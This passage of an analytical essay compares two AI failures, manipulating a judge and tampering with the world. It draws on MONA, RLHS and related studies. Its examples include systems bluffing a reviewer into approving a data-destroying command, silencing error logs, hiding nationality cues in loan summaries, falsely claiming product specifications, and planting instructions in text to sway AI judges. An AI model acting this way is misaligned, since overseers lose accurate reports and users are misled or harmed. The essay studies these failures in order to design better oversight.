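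The EU's AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques, but Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only if the techniques cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also point out that a small harm to each person may add up to a large harm to society. A regulator who looks for seriously harmed individuals could miss a model that makes millions of people slightly worse at checking what they read.

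These documents don't really compare judge manipulation with world tampering, because they divide the subject differently. They mostly use "manipulation" to mean someone using an AI to influence the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts this under misuse and covers a model's stealth separately, under misalignment. OpenAI's second level for loss of control includes a model that can hide flaws well enough to get past expert reviewers. This is judge manipulation, and OpenAI puts it in the same category as a model that evades its developer's control.

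## Can the two failures be kept apart?

A third position in the dispute is that ranking judge manipulation against world tampering is a mistake, because each turns into the other. OpenAI's grouping of the two failures points to this position.

### Problems that both designs share

Christiano discusses a related claim in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where he compares an agent that maximises approval with one that maximises a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is. A sceptic could say that the hard problems are equally serious for both agents.

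One of these problems is defining the target. To define approval, developers have to specify who the operator is and what that person would think "upon reflection", free of ordinary human mistakes. Defining good outcomes requires the same work, because that definition also has to capture somebody's considered wishes. The other problem is building a machine that reliably maximises whatever target it is given, which may be nearly as hard as controlling AI in general. On this view, an approval objective only moves the difficulty into the definition of approval or the inner workings of the agent.

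Christiano agreed that both designs need this work, but he still thought approval was much easier to define. In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows. Evaluating a whole future, possibly billions of years long, would take far more wisdom than anyone has.

He treats manipulation as a separate concern, on which the designs differ. A system that optimizes a reward signal has an incentive to manipulate it. Under an approval objective, the system has that incentive only when a person looks at the proposed action, not when someone carries it out. The claim of equal seriousness therefore applies to defining and pursuing a target, but it doesn't show that the two failures are equally dangerous.

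Christiano's warning about manipulation gives the third position better support. He expects a system to choose actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person views them, and this could compromise the channel that delivers the reward. Misleading the judge would then be a way of tampering with the reward mechanism.

### How a bluff becomes damage

The shop's reviewer believed the system's bluff that nobody used an old table of customer records, and mistakenly approved a command that destroyed the data. The system falsified no records. It gained nothing from the deletion, since its reward was the reviewer's rating, which it received before the command ran. But the damage is the kind that people fear from world tampering. In a blog post on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single-step hack will more often produce useless behaviour than serious harm because designers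 can limit what each step can do, but the shop had set no such limit.

A bluff can also open the way to deliberate tampering. Suppose the system asks for permission to edit the error log, supposedly to remove duplicate entries. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

- A bluff gets past the reviewer 40% of the time, and the system manages to falsify the log 30% of the time. If these are independent, both checks fail 12% of the time.
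- If a successful bluff also wins permission to edit the log, the system might falsify it 90% of the time after a bluff. Both checks then fail 36% of the time.
- Training the reviewer to fall for half as many bluffs reduces this to 18%.
- Taking away his power to grant the permission reduces it to 12%, even if he is as easy to fool as before.

### How a false log becomes an honest mistake

Tampering with the world can also become manipulation of the judge. This time the reviewer distrusts the system's explanation and asks for the error log from a trial run. The system has silenced the log, so he sees no errors and, reasoning soundly from false evidence, approves the page.

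Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an added instruction that hides error messages. If the agent hides the errors, an evaluator who sees only the output will overestimate how well it is doing.

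Distrusting quiet logs can also cause problems. In a second example, the agent can install another package with a log that shows only errors or one that adds more detail. The evaluator would rather not see the extra detail when the installation works. But if the evaluator is too sceptical, producing it still looks like the best choice to the agent.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work and gives the general form:

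o = O(τ)

Here τ is the full history of what the agent did and what happened, and O determines the part, o, that the evaluator sees. The agent gains a deceptive advantage if it raises the return the evaluator observes without serving the true objective. A misleading explanation and a suppressed log both fit this description, so the notation supports the view that they are one failure. But the shop can't use the notation to decide whether to train the reviewer or protect the log.

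With an AI judge, the two are even harder to separate. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes experiments in which instructions planted in the text under review steered AI judges towards a verdict the attacker had chosen. In other experiments, a little corrupted training data gave the judge a lasting bias. Planting instructions is similar to giving a reviewer a misleading explanation, and corrupting the training data is more like editing the shop's scoring script, but both attacks change the verdicts of the same software. Neither set of experiments shows a model working out on its own how to exploit its judge.

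### When approval depends on results

MONA removes the incentive to set up later hacks only if the overseer rates each action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without that condition in their loan setting. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changes, and let it accept or reject the loan. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. Because a different model made the decision, the agent could not coordinate its summary with a later decision of its own.

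Multi-step hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Changing only the nationality changed the decisions.

This hack combines both failures. The slanted summary influenced the frozen model much as it might influence a hurried loan officer. But the agent's reward came from the measured result of the decision, as it would under an outcome objective.

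A further test suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning goes through a similar stage. Throughout training, Farquhar's team gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early on, the frozen model did almost as well, so the slant worked on a reader with no special training. Later, the agent's lead grew because it had learned to write and read cues that the frozen model couldn't use as well. The hack exploited another model's habits at first, but came to need coordination between the agent's own steps.

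The researchers also list six ways an overseer could produce an approval rating, roughly from safest to least safe. In the shop, the overseer might rate the set of tests that the system writes before it writes the page.

| What the overseer does | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the job | The reviewer considers whether he could build a good page using these tests |
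| Predicts whether the action would help the AI finish the job | The reviewer considers whether the tests will help the system build a good page |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | Professional forecasters estimate the finished page's score |
| Finishes the job and uses the result | An engineer builds the page from these tests, and the shop scores it |
| Lets the AI finish the job in a simulator | The system builds the page and serves simulated customers |
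| Lets the AI finish the job for real | The shop waits for the live results |

An overseer who waits for live results has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. But the incentive to hack can return before anyone observes a result. In the loan setting, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. An overseer who relied on that forecast would unknowingly reward the hack. Rewarding a system for its predicted score is nearly as risky as rewarding it for the score itself if the forecasters are accurate but have no reason to ask how the system will get that score.

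However, MONA's developers are open to letting the overseer see some results. In the discussion of the blog post, developer Rohin Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action when an AI operates a computer. He thought this was probably safe and would prevent a lot of silly mistakes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test different kinds of approval in the grid with the camera and the boxes. The original MONA experiment there used a perfect approval signal, calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

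| Training | Hacked the camera | Did the intended job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from the original team's released data. With learned approval, the agent never hacked the camera, but it rarely did the job either. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. One of the classifiers also had to learn what the hack looked like, and developers can't teach it that for a hack they haven't discovered. The experiment shows that an imperfect judge can make MONA much less useful, but it's too small to show whether MONA stays safe with such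 a judge.

### Feedback after simulated results

Training on results has also made AI systems more honest, which is surprising if it brings hacking back. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. Buying an unsuitable one scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

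Another AI played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. When it gave them straight after the conversation, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. For the small model Llama-2-7B, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' true score fell to −0.71. The researchers then had a simulator show the likely result of each purchase before the rating. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18. The true score still reached 0.12 when the simulator was the chatbot's own, less accurate model.

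Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of a newer chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the purchase was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with answers written in advance, but the differences were large.

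The two experiments support opposite conclusions because the AI could influence different things in each. Liang's simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so a chatbot's claim that a television has 8K resolution can't change the simulated television. The chatbot can affect the result only by influencing what the shopper buys, and it scores best when the purchase is suitable. In the loan experiment, the frozen model takes the agent's summary as input, so the agent's words affect the result used to grade them. The score also rewards using nationality, which the designers didn't want. Feedback given after the results are known therefore works well if the AI can't alter the evidence and the score measures what people want.

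The shop could use this to check the claim that simultaneous purchases are no problem. It could simulate two customers buying the last item at the same time, using a copy of the page that the system can't edit, and show the reviewer the result before he gives his rating. But if the shop rated the system's tests by how well its later code passed them, it would reward weak tests again.

Liang's method also has gaps. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot talked someone out of buying a suitable television, that person would have no bad purchase to regret. Williams's model similarly learned to discourage users from booking. Liang and colleagues also say that jobs with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. For future systems far more capable than people, Farquhar's team prefers ratings based on foresight, with other methods to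 deal with single-step hacks. Neither team tried its method in the other's setting, so there is no direct comparison.

### What still separates them

The conversions make it hard to defend a ranking that applies everywhere. But someone designing the shop's checks still has to treat the two failures differently.

If the reviewer relies on the error log, the shop should protect the log first, because a false log will mislead even a better reviewer. Keeping it accurate also helps a mediocre one. If he approves changes based only on the explanation, an accurate log will reveal a deleted table only after it is gone. In that case, the shop needs to improve the review first, or stop him from approving irreversible changes on his own.

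The failures also differ in who can catch them. A second reviewer may see through a bluff that fooled the first, but a falsified log will probably mislead them both, so the shop will need someone who has evidence besides the log.

Finally, a bluff usually does material damage only when someone acts on it, so the shop can wait a day between approving an irreversible command and running it, which gives a colleague time to check. The delay doesn't help if the system deletes the records itself to protect its score. But if no person is involved, and an AI judge approves commands that run immediately, a bluff can destroy the customer records as quickly as tampering could.
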